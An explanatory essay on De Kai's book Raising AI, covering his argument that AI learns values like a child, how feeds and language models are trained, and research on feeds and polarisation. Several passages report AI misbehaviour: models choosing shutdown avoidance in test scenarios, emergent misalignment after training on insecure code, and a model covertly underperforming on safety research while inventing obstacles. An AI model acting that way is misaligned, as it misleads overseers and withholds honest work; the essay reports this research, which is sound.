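# De Kai's Raising AI: the case for parenting artificial minds

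## What is Raising AI, and who is De Kai?

*Raising AI: An Essential Guide to Parenting Our Future* is a book by De Kai, a computer scientist who has spent most of his career on machine translation. It argues that artificial intelligence (AI) systems pick up their behaviour from the people around them, much as children do, and that ordinary people therefore have something like a parent's duties towards AI. MIT Press released the book on 3 June 2025, according to the South China Morning Post's *AI scientist De Kai offers a new vision for ‘parenting’ AI*, and The Bookseller's *Raising AI* dates the paperback to 2 June 2026. Penguin Random House, its distributor, says the book is for the general public "as well as thought leaders, scientists, parents, and goofballs".

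*Raising AI* is a book for general readers, but a university press published it and sent the drafts to anonymous academic reviewers. Its copyright page forbids anyone to use the text to train AI systems. This is odd, because De Kai (2025) argues that readers must understand that "we are the training data". Training data are the examples, such as text, images or records of clicks, from which an AI system learns.

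De Kai proposes thinking of AI as a child, instead of using the older images of a slave or a god. In an interview on the Secure Talk Podcast, he said that people who call AI "just a tool" talk as if it were the next carburettor or washing machine, but a carburettor has no opinions and no influence over a population. He finds the malevolent god of Hollywood films entertaining and does not dismiss the questions it raises, but he thinks it distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. He thinks a child is a better comparison because a child watches, imitates, wants approval, and then carries what it has learned back into society. In *Why AI today is more toddler than Terminator*, an adapted extract, De Kai (2025) calls the picture of AIs as machines under human control "existentially perilous".

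The argument draws on a lot of psychology and some history of AI. According to Mindplex's review, *We are the training data* (2025), the book starts from an "artificial society" in which AIs spread ideas, then turns to what the systems can and cannot do, and then to human and artificial bias. Here De Kai introduces "neginformation", his word for partial truths that mislead by leaving out crucial context. Later chapters deal with language and storytelling, and the last parts give advice on parenting.

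### What the book counts as an AI

De Kai uses "AI" to mean more than the chatbots and agents that someone reading the book in 2026 will probably think of, and most of what he means is older. In the extract, he defines AI as a field of science, like physics, in which researchers build models to explain human intelligence, and he warns against tying the word to any one technique. His examples include the programs that fill social media and news feeds, answer search queries, and pick what to promote on YouTube, Amazon or Netflix. Most of these are recommender systems, which predict what a user will engage with and use that prediction to choose what to show. Chatbots, which run on large language models (systems trained to predict text), come last in his list.

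This emphasis explains why Penguin Random House describes the artificial children as having "adopted" humanity 10 to 20 years ago, which makes them "tweens" by now. ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so the description must refer to the feeds.

It also explains the book's most striking number, the "perhaps 800 billion AIs" that share the world with 8 billion people. De Kai gave the calculation on the Secure Talk Podcast: each person has at least a hundred AIs on their devices (a YouTube AI, a Reddit AI, a Netflix AI and so on), and 8 billion times 100 is 800 billion. The estimate is generous, because it assumes that everyone alive has a full set of apps, including infants and people without a phone, and it counts YouTube's recommender separately for every user. Counting each company's system once would give a far smaller total. The figure better describes how many relationships people have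 with such software than how many separate minds exist. Framing it this way matters to the book's argument because "your YouTube AI" sounds like something a single household could raise.

### A different question from the usual one

Much technical work on AI safety concerns alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend and to act on acceptable values. Researchers usually treat it as a problem for developers, who have to make a powerful system safe and find out whether they have succeeded. De Kai asks instead what the AIs already in use are learning from the rest of us. In his worst case, he expects people, set against one another by badly raised AIs and armed with AI weapons, to destroy humanity before any machine does.

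De Kai thinks the work of developers and regulators is worthwhile. Georgetown University's *AI Pioneer De Kai Urges Humans to ‘Parent’ Artificial Intelligence Responsibly*, an account of a talk he gave there to more than 200 people, reports that he and his colleagues continue to work on regulation and on guardrails at technology companies. He told the audience that neither "change[s] the fact that we're the parental role models". He then said the engineers in the room would know that people in the field really control only a few things, including the training data.

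The "we" in that passage can refer to two groups. Everyone who posts, clicks or writes is part of the training data. The people who control that data, in an engineer's sense, decide which posts and clicks go into the system and what it should learn from them. A parent plays both roles to some extent, and a large part of the book's task is to establish whether a member of the public does too.

### From hand-written rules to translation

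De Kai's surname is Wu, and his research appears under the name Dekai Wu, but he now uses only his given name professionally. He earned a first degree in computer engineering at the University of California, San Diego, in 1984, then a doctorate at Berkeley. After a postdoctoral fellowship in Toronto, he joined the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) in 1992. These dates come from HKUST's *Dekai WU*; the South China Morning Post places his doctoral research in the early 1980s, which is too early if he graduated in 1984. He also holds a post at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley and has served on the board of The Future Society, a think tank that works on AI ethics.

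At Berkeley, De Kai joined a group that was writing rules by hand for the Unix Consultant, a program that answered questions about the Unix operating system in ordinary English. He told the Secure Talk Podcast that within a week he decided the method would never scale, since nobody could write rules for everything a person might talk about. He favoured a statistical approach, in which the machine estimates from examples which words and meanings go together, and with what confidence. His father, a theoretical physicist, had taught him probability when he was seven by having him count the colours of passing cars. Google (2019), in a set of biographies, credits him as one of the first to argue, in his thesis, that language processing should move to machine learning.

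The book's vocabulary reflects that old dispute. De Kai calls AI that relies on explicit symbolic reasoning "thinking AI" and AI that relies on statistical pattern recognition "feeling AI". Mindplex reports that he classes today's language models mainly as feeling AI and that, although he opposed rule-based AI as a young man, he now believes human-level intelligence needs both kinds.

De Kai found a use for the statistics in Hong Kong. The city was still British, and as he remembers it, the small English-speaking class and the Chinese-speaking majority could barely communicate with each other. He thought machine translation might prevent misunderstanding between them. The Legislative Council published its transcripts in both languages, and with enough pairs of matching sentences, a program can learn which Chinese words tend to correspond to which English ones. HKUST describes his engine as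 the first to learn Chinese–English translation entirely by itself in this way. He put a translator on the web in 1995.

His best-known theoretical contribution is inversion transduction grammar, which generates a sentence and its translation together. At each step, the two parts of a phrase either keep the same order in both languages or swap places in one of them. This covers much of the reordering that translation requires while keeping the search for a good translation manageable. The Association for Computational Linguistics cited this work when it made him one of its 17 founding fellows in 2011. The honour is better evidence of his standing than the book's jacket copy because it reflects the judgement of his peers.

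The book's jacket publicity makes a stronger claim, that his translator "spawned" Google Translate, Yahoo Translate and Microsoft's Bing translator. De Kai uses the same verb in the preface, but there he says his research pioneered the online translators that spawned them. Histories of Google Translate name Franz Och as its chief architect. Och trained in Germany, wrote his 2002 dissertation at Aachen on statistical machine translation, and worked at the University of Southern California before joining Google. He and De Kai belonged to the same research movement, and ideas travelled freely within it, so some influence is likely. But "spawned" suggests descent, so it is safer to call the 1995 service a "predecessor" of Google Translate, as HKUST did even though it had every reason to promote the work.

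De Kai's translation work also matters to the book because it led to what he calls his Oppenheimer moment. He told the Secure Talk Podcast that he realised about a decade ago that techniques he had helped pioneer so that groups could understand each other were running the feeds and search engines that, in his view, drove them apart. He blames how companies deployed the techniques, not the techniques themselves.

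### The council that lasted nine days

The preface opens in 2019, when Google appointed De Kai to an unpaid seat on its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC). Google announced the council on 26 March in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). Its eight outside members were to meet four times that year to discuss hard cases under Google's AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. They included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, the former diplomat William Burns, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington.

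The council collapsed almost at once. Alessandro Acquisti, who studies the economics of privacy, turned down his seat within days. On 1 April a group of Google employees published an open letter demanding James's removal. De Kai was still giving interviews as a council member. On 3 April TechNode's *People need to wake up to dangers of AI* (2019) reported his warning that "the cat is out of the bag" and his complaint that "fourth industrial revolution" was the wrong name for what was coming. The next day Google ended the council and said it was going "back to the drawing board".

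De Kai sees fear on every side of the ATEAC affair. Googlers feared for their diversity values, conservatives for their traditional ways of life, and LGBTQ+ people for their safety and their families. AI-run social media then amplified these fears, which he finds ironic because he had joined the council to work on that problem. He also blames misinformation. The BBC called ATEAC an independent oversight board, but it was neither independent nor responsible for oversight. He describes its job as bringing voices from outside Google's "California culture bubble" to the people inside the company who had oversight.

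Fear of losing their values does not describe the employees' stated reasons very well. Kowitt (2019), in *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council*, quotes their letter's charge that Google's version of ethics "values proximity to power over the wellbeing of trans people" and of other LGBTQ people and immigrants. De Kai's preface mentions one tweet by James, about transgender people and restrooms, but the letter cited several, including one opposing the Equality Act, a bill to outlaw discrimination based on sex, sexual orientation and gender identity. The employees argued that someone with those views would undermine Google's position on fairness in AI, one of the subjects the council was set up to discuss. Liz Fong-Jones, a former employee who signed, told Kowitt that staff had been asking Google to bring marginalised people into its discussions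 of AI and that the company had done the opposite. According to press reports, about 2,400 to 2,500 employees signed the petition against James.

Critics also faulted the council's design. O'Brien and Lerman's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* quotes the researcher Ben Wagner, who saw ATEAC as part of a trend of "ethics-washing", or shows of ethical concern that help companies avoid regulation. In MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, about a dozen experts explained what had gone wrong. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute wanted such boards to have real oversight authority, Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness wanted them to be able to reject projects, and Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University doubted that four meetings a year could change anything. Bryson, however, thought political diversity on the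 panel made sense and did not believe Google had set it up for show.

De Kai is right about the council's role, which Google's announcement describes as advising alongside the company's internal governance. But the lack of power he cites to correct the BBC is what Richardson and Gregory objected to. The BBC's error also does little to explain the protest, since employees who thought James unfit to advise on fairness would have thought so whether the council had oversight or only gave advice. De Kai also claims that AI-driven feeds inflamed the dispute. They may have, but the preface includes no measurement of this, and the letter and petition look like a fairly ordinary disagreement about who should sit on an ethics panel, which people can have without such feeds.

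De Kai treats the episode as a symbol of a society in which fear spreads faster than understanding, and his preface makes four demands in response. First, people must recognise what is happening and stop assuming that things will right themselves as they always have. Second, each person must act as a guardian and role model for the AIs that mimic and amplify human behaviour. Third, societies must face the awkward trade-offs openly, so that they can jointly write guidelines for the systems that determine what everyone does and does not see. Fourth, AI must help human culture change far faster than it ever has, above all by helping people understand how other groups see the world.

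## Do AI systems learn values the way children do?

De Kai argues in the book that AI systems learn values the way children do, and he means it fairly literally. In the adapted extract, he writes that AI has "shifted from nature to nurture", meaning that examples have replaced hand-written rules. He adds that a modern system could even develop a paranoid personality. Today's AIs "learn by copying their elders and peers", and the elders are people, hence the slogan "we are the training data". Team Human's *De Kai*, the page for a podcast interview, concludes that how people behave in front of AIs matters more than what people tell AIs.

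The comparison is much older than the book. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing suggested that instead of trying to simulate an adult's mind, researchers should write a simpler "child machine" and then educate it, partly with rewards and punishments. He hoped the initial program would be easy to write, because he guessed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". De Kai's comparison is strongest if Turing was right, because then nearly everything depends on the education.

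According to De Kai, AI systems absorb human bias. Mindplex lists cognitive, algorithmic and inductive biases among the book's subjects. An inductive bias is an assumption that lets a learner generalize from the examples it has seen to new cases, and every learner needs one.

De Kai uses "feeling AI" to describe language models' reliance on fast, intuitive thought, not to suggest that they have emotions. On the Secure Talk Podcast he contrasted this with slow, deliberate thought, a distinction psychologists also draw, and guessed that the fast kind makes up 90 to 99% of what goes on in a human head. Language models have little of the slow kind, so in his view they "don't have belief systems", although some early rule-based programs had rudimentary ones. Mindplex's reviewer doubts this and suspects that human belief systems are mainly feeling too. De Kai's view is also hard to reconcile with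 Artificiality Institute's *De Kai* (2025), a podcast description in which AIs imitate people's "attitudes, behaviors, and belief systems". Both can be true only if a system can reproduce the outward signs of a belief without holding it. Researchers can test the book's claim without settling this question, by measuring what a system tends to do when it has a choice.

### How a feed learns from clicks

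Each time a recommender system shows someone a post, it logs the post, the person and the response, such as a click, forty seconds of viewing, a like or a scroll past. It represents every person and every post as a list of numbers, which start out random. To estimate the chance of a click, a simple version multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. If the estimate was 0.2 and the person did click, training adjusts both lists slightly so that the next estimate is higher. After billions of these adjustments, people with similar tastes have similar lists, and one person's click changes what strangers see. This is why Mindplex's reviewer resolved, after reading the book, to stop liking posts on impulse.

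The company still has to decide how much a click should count. A typical system estimates the probability of several reactions to each post, multiplies each probability by a weight, and ranks the posts by the total. In the weights that Twitter published in 2023, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. People then react to the highest-ranked posts, and their reactions are logged for the next round of training.

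This partly resembles childhood, since children repeat what gets a reaction, and many small reactions probably teach them more than one lecture. But De Kai's word "imitate" fits badly here. If a user clicks on insults, the system learns that this user clicks on insults; it does not become insulting. The software builds a model of the user, and the company's weights determine what it does with that model. A user who replies angrily to an offensive post may be trying to set a good example, but under weights like Twitter's the reply counts strongly in the post's favour.

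### How a language model learns

"Imitate" is a much better word for pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. Software splits a very large body of text, most of it by human writers, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. Formally, it minimises the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the whole collection, and nobody has to mark any of the text as good or bad.

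A child also absorbs language, but from people who want the child to understand. Nautilus describes children's learning as social from the beginning, with even toddlers knowing that a speaker's words express the speaker's thoughts and not the toddler's. Amii's *Language Learning in LLMs and Babies* compares pretraining to sitting a baby in front of a browser that loads random pages all day, where a technical manual is as likely to come first as a page for children. It matters more for values that a child grows up to be more or less one person, while a pretrained model can continue the text of a bully or a peacemaker, depending on how the text begins.

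Post-training narrows this range. The developer first trains the model on example conversations that show how an assistant should respond. The developer then adjusts the model using pairs of answers, making the one marked as better more likely. The last step is often reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. The scores may come from human raters, another model or an automatic check, such as whether a program runs.

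The example conversations are the closest thing in AI to a deliberate upbringing, because someone at the developer has thought about how the model should behave and demonstrated it. The essay *Raising AI by lowering expectations* therefore casts training engineers as the early parents and users as the surrounding community. Reinforcement learning is less like upbringing than it seems, because a parent who rewards a child usually knows what the child did, while an automatic score can reward a trick that nobody noticed.

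A model's parameters stay fixed after training. Scolding a chatbot changes the rest of that conversation, and perhaps notes the product saves, but it doesn't change the model unless the developer later trains it on the exchange.

### The detached lever

Treating an AI well might not make it turn out well, even if it copies people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, argued this in a 2008 essay on what he called the Detached Lever Fallacy. The name comes from a science fiction plot in which the heroes find an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. They pull a lever off its bridge and take it home, as if the lever alone gave the ship this ability. Yudkowsky thinks kind parenting is like that lever, because it works on children through mechanisms that evolution built into them.

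Yudkowsky argued from biology. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs more genetic equipment than one that always grows it, since it must also detect the cold and connect the detector to the fur. An observer who sees the fur follow the cold attributes it entirely to the cold. Children also need genetic equipment to respond to their upbringing, which is why a fish can't be raised in a religion. Nor do children always copy what they are given. Those who hear a jumble of half-formed languages come to speak a fully grammatical one. Yudkowsky concluded that a machine would respond to loving parents only if its designers had worked out how to make it respond, and that they would find it easier to build in the kindness directly.

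This is a good objection to Turing's notebook analogy, and it has some support from cognitive science. In MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, Joshua Tenenbaum, who heads a cognitive science group there, says AI can "start very dumb and become very smart", whereas humans "are intelligent from the start". Part of what Yudkowsky had in mind is called inductive bias in machine learning. De Kai's book discusses it, but the slogan "from nature to nurture" leaves it out.

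However, Yudkowsky was imagining programmers who would have to write a machine's emotional responses line by line, and nobody built language models that way. Training on human text gives these models some machinery for responding to examples, and researchers can now test what that machinery does.

### Good examples, bad examples and rewards

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came close to running an experiment on upbringing. They compared four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and about 550 billion tokens of training text. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on text filtered with a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI. The other two got the ordinary text with about 1% machine-written documents added, such as news articles, lectures and science fiction, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs behaved badly in one model's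 documents and well in the other's.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 short scenarios. Each scenario had one acceptable action and one unacceptable but tempting one, such as avoiding shutdown. The researchers had generated no matching documents for 1,503 of the scenarios, to test whether any effect would carry over to them. The table shows how often the models chose the unacceptable action before post-training.

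| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, which carried over to new scenarios and persisted after post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of answers. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The bad examples had a much smaller effect, raising the rate of bad choices from 45% to 51%. Choosing at random between two options would give 50%, so this rise may show a model with no particular leaning more than one that has learned to misbehave.

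This result partly supports De Kai. What people had written about AI, from films to research papers, made the ordinary model worse than the filtered one, so in that sense people were the training data. Yudkowsky's prediction looks too pessimistic for language models, which do pick up something like good conduct from descriptions of it. But the descriptions were of AIs, and another AI wrote them. Team Human's maxim about behaving well in front of AIs does not really apply, because to a language model in pretraining a person's conduct is just more text. The added 1% came to about 5.5 billion tokens, or roughly 40,000 novels, and whoever assembles the training data can add that much far more easily than any member of the public.

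After post-training, the model that had seen the bad examples behaved better than the ordinary model, which would surprise a parent. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made bad conduct easier to target in post-training. Their models were small, the tests were multiple-choice, and the post-training did not include the reinforcement learning that leading developers use, so larger systems could respond differently.

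Training a model on one kind of bad behaviour can also make it behave badly in unrelated situations. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had already been through post-training, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. The examples had nothing to do with AI or ethics. On a selected set of unrelated questions, about 20% of the new model's answers were misaligned, including some that recommended enslaving humans, while the original model gave no such answers. The bad behaviour did not spread when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, even though the code was just as insecure.

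So the apparent intention behind an example affects what a model learns from it, as it does with children. But the model's reaction is more extreme than a child's would normally be, since a teenager who learns to cut corners at work does not normally start recommending slavery. Tice and colleagues also found that good examples in pretraining did not protect a model against this effect. Yudkowsky was right that a learner's response to its upbringing depends on how the learner works, and researchers are finding out how language models work through experiments.

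Imitation may explain even less of what happens in reinforcement learning. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without admitting it. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had essentially no gap.

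The gap grew during reinforcement learning. OpenAI did not find the exact cause, but it associates the drop with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks. Those doubts could well come partly from human writing, so imitation may have played a part. But a developer who checked only the examples in the training data would have missed a habit that grew while the model practised for rewards, and the public does not set those rewards.

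### Big and dumb, small and smart

When the book came out, De Kai had a low opinion of what this kind of learning can achieve. Mindplex quotes him as saying that current systems manage only "the three Rs" (regurgitation, routine and remixing), using massive but unthinking computing power. In his view, "big and dumb" AI would first have to become "small and smart" to reach human-level intelligence.

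The verdict on the three Rs is now out of date. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems, and withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, October 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*). A system cannot regurgitate a proof that nobody has written. If the proofs count as remixing, so does a good deal of human mathematics. Even critics such as Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medalists agreed in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026) that AI can now solve major problems, though they objected that the real goal is understanding.

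De Kai did allow for progress, predicting in the extract that any weakness in today's models is "inevitably going to be addressed shortly". His belief that AI needs both feeling and thinking has held up better than the three Rs. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) reports that about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with code that a computer can check step by step. Such checking is symbolic reasoning of the kind he calls thinking.

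"Small and smart" rests on comparing how much data machines and children need. According to the Secure Talk Podcast's episode page, AI needs 15 million times more data than a child. The basis for this figure is in the interview, where the host, Justin Beals, recalls from the book that a four-year-old has heard 15 million words and that a language model needs the square of that number, or 225 trillion. De Kai replies that he was only trying to convey the order of magnitude.

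The arithmetic does not work even for that purpose. Dividing a number's square by the number gives the same number back, so "15 million times" just repeats the child's word count. If the child had heard twice as many words, the formula would make AI look twice as inefficient. The count is also low for a four-year-old. Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, said on a Stanford Engineering podcast that a child has probably heard 15 million words by 16 months.

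A fairer estimate starts from about 100 million words, the larger of the two limits in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on human-scale data. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* describes the competition's datasets as closer to what a child hears by age 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, which is about 150,000 times as much, or somewhat less after converting tokens to words. This ratio fits Frank's (2023) estimate of a gap of three to five orders of magnitude and is about a hundredth of the podcast's figure.

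De Kai's underlying point still holds after the correction. Frank says toddlers start to produce sentences after 10 to 30 million words. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him telling MIT Technology Review that GPT-2 trained on 30 million words gives "a nonsense generator". But children also learn from visual data. In The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun points out that a four-year-old has taken in roughly 10^14 bytes through the eyes, about as much data as all the text on the internet.

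Researchers are working on smaller learners. Wilcox et al. (2025), who organised BabyLM, argue that models able to learn from human-scale data would help both language technology and the study of human language. Many teams in BabyLM's first round tried ordering the text from simple to hard, as a parent or teacher might, but mostly gained little. An article in a Russian science magazine, *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026), reported on a network that learned from recordings of infants' surroundings and gained vocabulary at the same pace as real children. However, the mathematics results suggest that De Kai had the order wrong, since AI became capable of original proofs without first becoming small.

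### The last human parents

De Kai thinks people have little time left to influence the values AIs learn. In his talk at Georgetown University, he said "we are the last generation of humans that gets to parent AIs", because AIs in the labs will be the primary parents of later AIs. On the page for episode *269* of the podcast AI and You, he calls this position "privileged - or unfortunate" and says people have "one shot" at getting it right.

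The change he describes had started well before he gave the talk. In 2022 Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and is then trained using a model's judgements of which answers are better. Researchers now routinely use AI-written text as well. Tice and colleagues used six models from several developers to write almost 15 million documents, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to write the test questions.

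People are still involved, though. They wrote Anthropic's principles, and Tice and colleagues decided what the AI-written documents should teach. Those documents made up about 1% of the training text, and the rest came mostly from the web. As long as developers keep training on web text, what people wrote decades ago will continue to shape new models. "Last generation" is a reasonable forecast about who will do most of the day-to-day teaching, but it is less convincing about who will choose what to teach, a decision developers can keep or give away.

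The "one shot" claim is harder to defend, because a developer, unlike a parent, can start again by retraining a model or building another. Tice and colleagues also found that the good examples worked even when they came very late. A model that received them only in the final 1% of its training before post-training later chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model that had them throughout.

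## What danger does the book see, and can ordinary users reduce it?

De Kai considers the problem urgent because he thinks badly raised AIs are already harming people. In his account, feeds, search engines and chatbots learn what frightens their users and amplify it across society. They also hide what other groups think and spread half-truths about them. People fear what they do not know, and in the talk that Georgetown University reported, he said that fear "tends to slide into anger and hatred", then into demonisation and finally dehumanisation. Meanwhile, AI is arming the people who hate each other. In the preface, De Kai points to fleets of lethal drones made from 3D-printed and commodity parts in Ukraine, Sudan, Myanmar and elsewhere, and he expects AI to spread bioweapons next. He writes that somebody is going to fire such weapons out of fear, and he therefore claims that humanity may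 destroy itself before AI can.

The preface gives evidence for only some of these steps. The version a bookseller published as De Kai's *An Excerpt from Raising AI* includes the endnotes. They cite four sources on weapons, one on the strength of fear, and an episode of De Kai's own podcast, none of which is about feeds.

De Kai cites good evidence on drones, a 2024 New York Times report on how they had changed Myanmar's civil war. His evidence on bioweapons is weaker than the preface suggests. One source is a 2024 study by RAND, a research institute, in which teams planned biological attacks using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. RAND found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. The Guardian article he also cites covers an earlier report from the same project. The RAND study was an odd source to cite for "mass proliferation of bioweapons tomorrow".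 Still, language models have improved enormously since then, so its result is no reassurance about today's systems.

De Kai also writes that hunger can override fear, but that fear is stronger than anger, and anger is stronger than hope and love. His source for this ranking is a 2007 University of Bath news item about a study in which fear was better than hope at getting people who worried about their bodies to exercise. The study has no bearing on anger or love and little on politics.

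The book first gives evidence about feeds in chapter 13, where De Kai tells the story of a man named Caleb. YouTube videos led him to QAnon and InfoWars, and he got out five years later with the help of people who work on deradicalisation. InfoWars and similar organisations hired a video maker, Caolan Robertson, to attract viewers like Caleb. Robertson had learned that YouTube's recommender would promote a controversial video over a duller, more balanced one. Their testimony shows that a feed can help radicalise someone, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

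### What people never see

De Kai uses the phrase "algorithmic censorship" for the power of AI systems to decide what people do not see. A feed that picks 50 or 100 items a day for someone hides billions of others. Any AI with that job is "by definition, an algorithmic censor", he writes. He doesn't mean this as criticism, since nobody could review the whole internet personally. A librarian would also be a censor by this definition, so the word sounds more sinister than what it describes. De Kai worries that people cannot notice an omission. He thinks chatbots make this worse, because their summaries also leave most things out and are so fluent that nobody suspects a gap.

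Some omissions are worse than others. De Kai (2025), in *How Partial Truths Are A Threat To Democracy*, a TEDx talk, describes a video of a dozen people beating and kicking two others. Most viewers side with the two, until they see the preceding 20 seconds, in which the pair were firing guns at an unarmed crowd. Nothing in the short version is false. This is neginformation, and De Kai arrives at the idea by sorting misleading information in two ways:

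| | Spread by people who mean harm | Spread carelessly by ordinary people |
|---|---|---|
| **Outright falsehood** | Disinformation | Misinformation |
| **Partial truth that omits crucial context** | Malinformation | Neginformation |

De Kai adds neginformation to the three categories in the standard scheme, which the researchers Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan introduced. He considers it the most dangerous of the four for democracies because well-meaning relatives who reshare everything, whom he calls Uncle Mikes, far outnumber liars. Fact-checkers will find nothing false in Uncle Mike's posts, and software that looks for bad actors won't flag him.

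The category is useful, and careless half-truths plausibly outnumber lies, though De Kai gives no figures for either. Fact-checkers have also paid more attention to omissions than he suggests. In 2020, for example, Facebook gave its outside fact-checkers a "missing context" label.

De Kai often asks people how much of what an AI shows them should confirm what they already believe. If someone searches for "climate change is a hoax perpetrated by the Chinese", nearly everyone wants the results to include other views. They freeze when he asks whether that means 50/50 or 80/20, and when he presses them, their answers form a bell curve. Many also change their answer when the search is about whether the Earth is flat or the Holocaust happened. He therefore suggests criteria drawn from science and critical thinking, such as verifiability, logical consistency, expert consensus and the inclusion of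 crucial context, and he wants companies to be fully open about the criteria they use. His suggested criteria may conflict with his hope that people will hear more from groups they fear, since a feed that followed expert consensus would sometimes show less of what those groups believe.

### Do feeds make people hostile?

Feeds that rank posts by engagement do amplify hostility. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for each of about 800 users in early 2023 with the newest tweets from accounts that user followed. Among political tweets, 62% of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52% of the newest ones. Users said the algorithm's choices made them feel worse about the other political side, and they didn't prefer those choices to the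 newest tweets.

The social network Bluesky lets outsiders build feed algorithms, so William Brady and colleagues built their own. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how they randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. The feed that ranked posts by predicted engagement showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content before the election, and nearly 80% more after it, than the feed that showed the newest posts first. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. But they did not post, like or share any differently. That does not fit well with a theory in which people and AIs keep making each other worse, though eight weeks may have been too short for the effect to show.

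The evidence that feeds hide the other side is weaker. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 users of X, formerly Twitter, about their values and then examined their feeds. The algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them, according to Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026). Earlier studies of Google's search engine and YouTube also found little evidence of "filter bubbles", in which people see only views like their own. De Kai could reply that a feed can show plenty of the other side and still hide its reasonable members. This would fit Brady's observation that a few extreme users write a disproportionate share of toxic posts. But then seeing more of the other side might not help much.

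Hostile posts change how people feel about their opponents, though not by much. The clearest test is *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025). During the 2024 campaign, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight warning signs, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to working with the other party, and flagged posts with at least four. The feeds stayed unchanged for three days. For the next week, the extension moved flagged posts down for some people and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

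Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Piccardi and colleagues found that the ratings rose by 2.11 points among people who saw fewer hostile posts and fell by 2.48 among people who saw more. They compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. The reduced version also made people about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad on a 100-point scale while they were using the feed, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey. Nearly three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers did not ask about fear, the emotion De Kai's argument depends on.

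A larger and longer experiment found a similarly small effect. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five ranking methods by using a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. On average, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Two methods had a clear effect on their own. One added news from 95 credible outlets, and the other promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones. People did not become better informed about the news, more empathetic towards the other party or less supportive of partisan violence, and they reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform made the same changes for everyone.

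Other experiments found no effect on hostility. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned 4,965 users to either X's algorithm or a newest-first feed for seven weeks in 2023, and neither changed how people felt about the two parties. A large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election also found no effect on hostility from replacing the algorithm with a newest-first feed. One likely reason for the difference is that Piccardi and Stray targeted particular kinds of posts, while a newest-first feed still contains any angry posts that people's friends write.

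But an algorithm may have done harm even if a study finds no effect from switching it off. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched from newest-first to X's algorithm moved towards conservative positions on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations. People who switched from the algorithm to newest-first did not move back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off.

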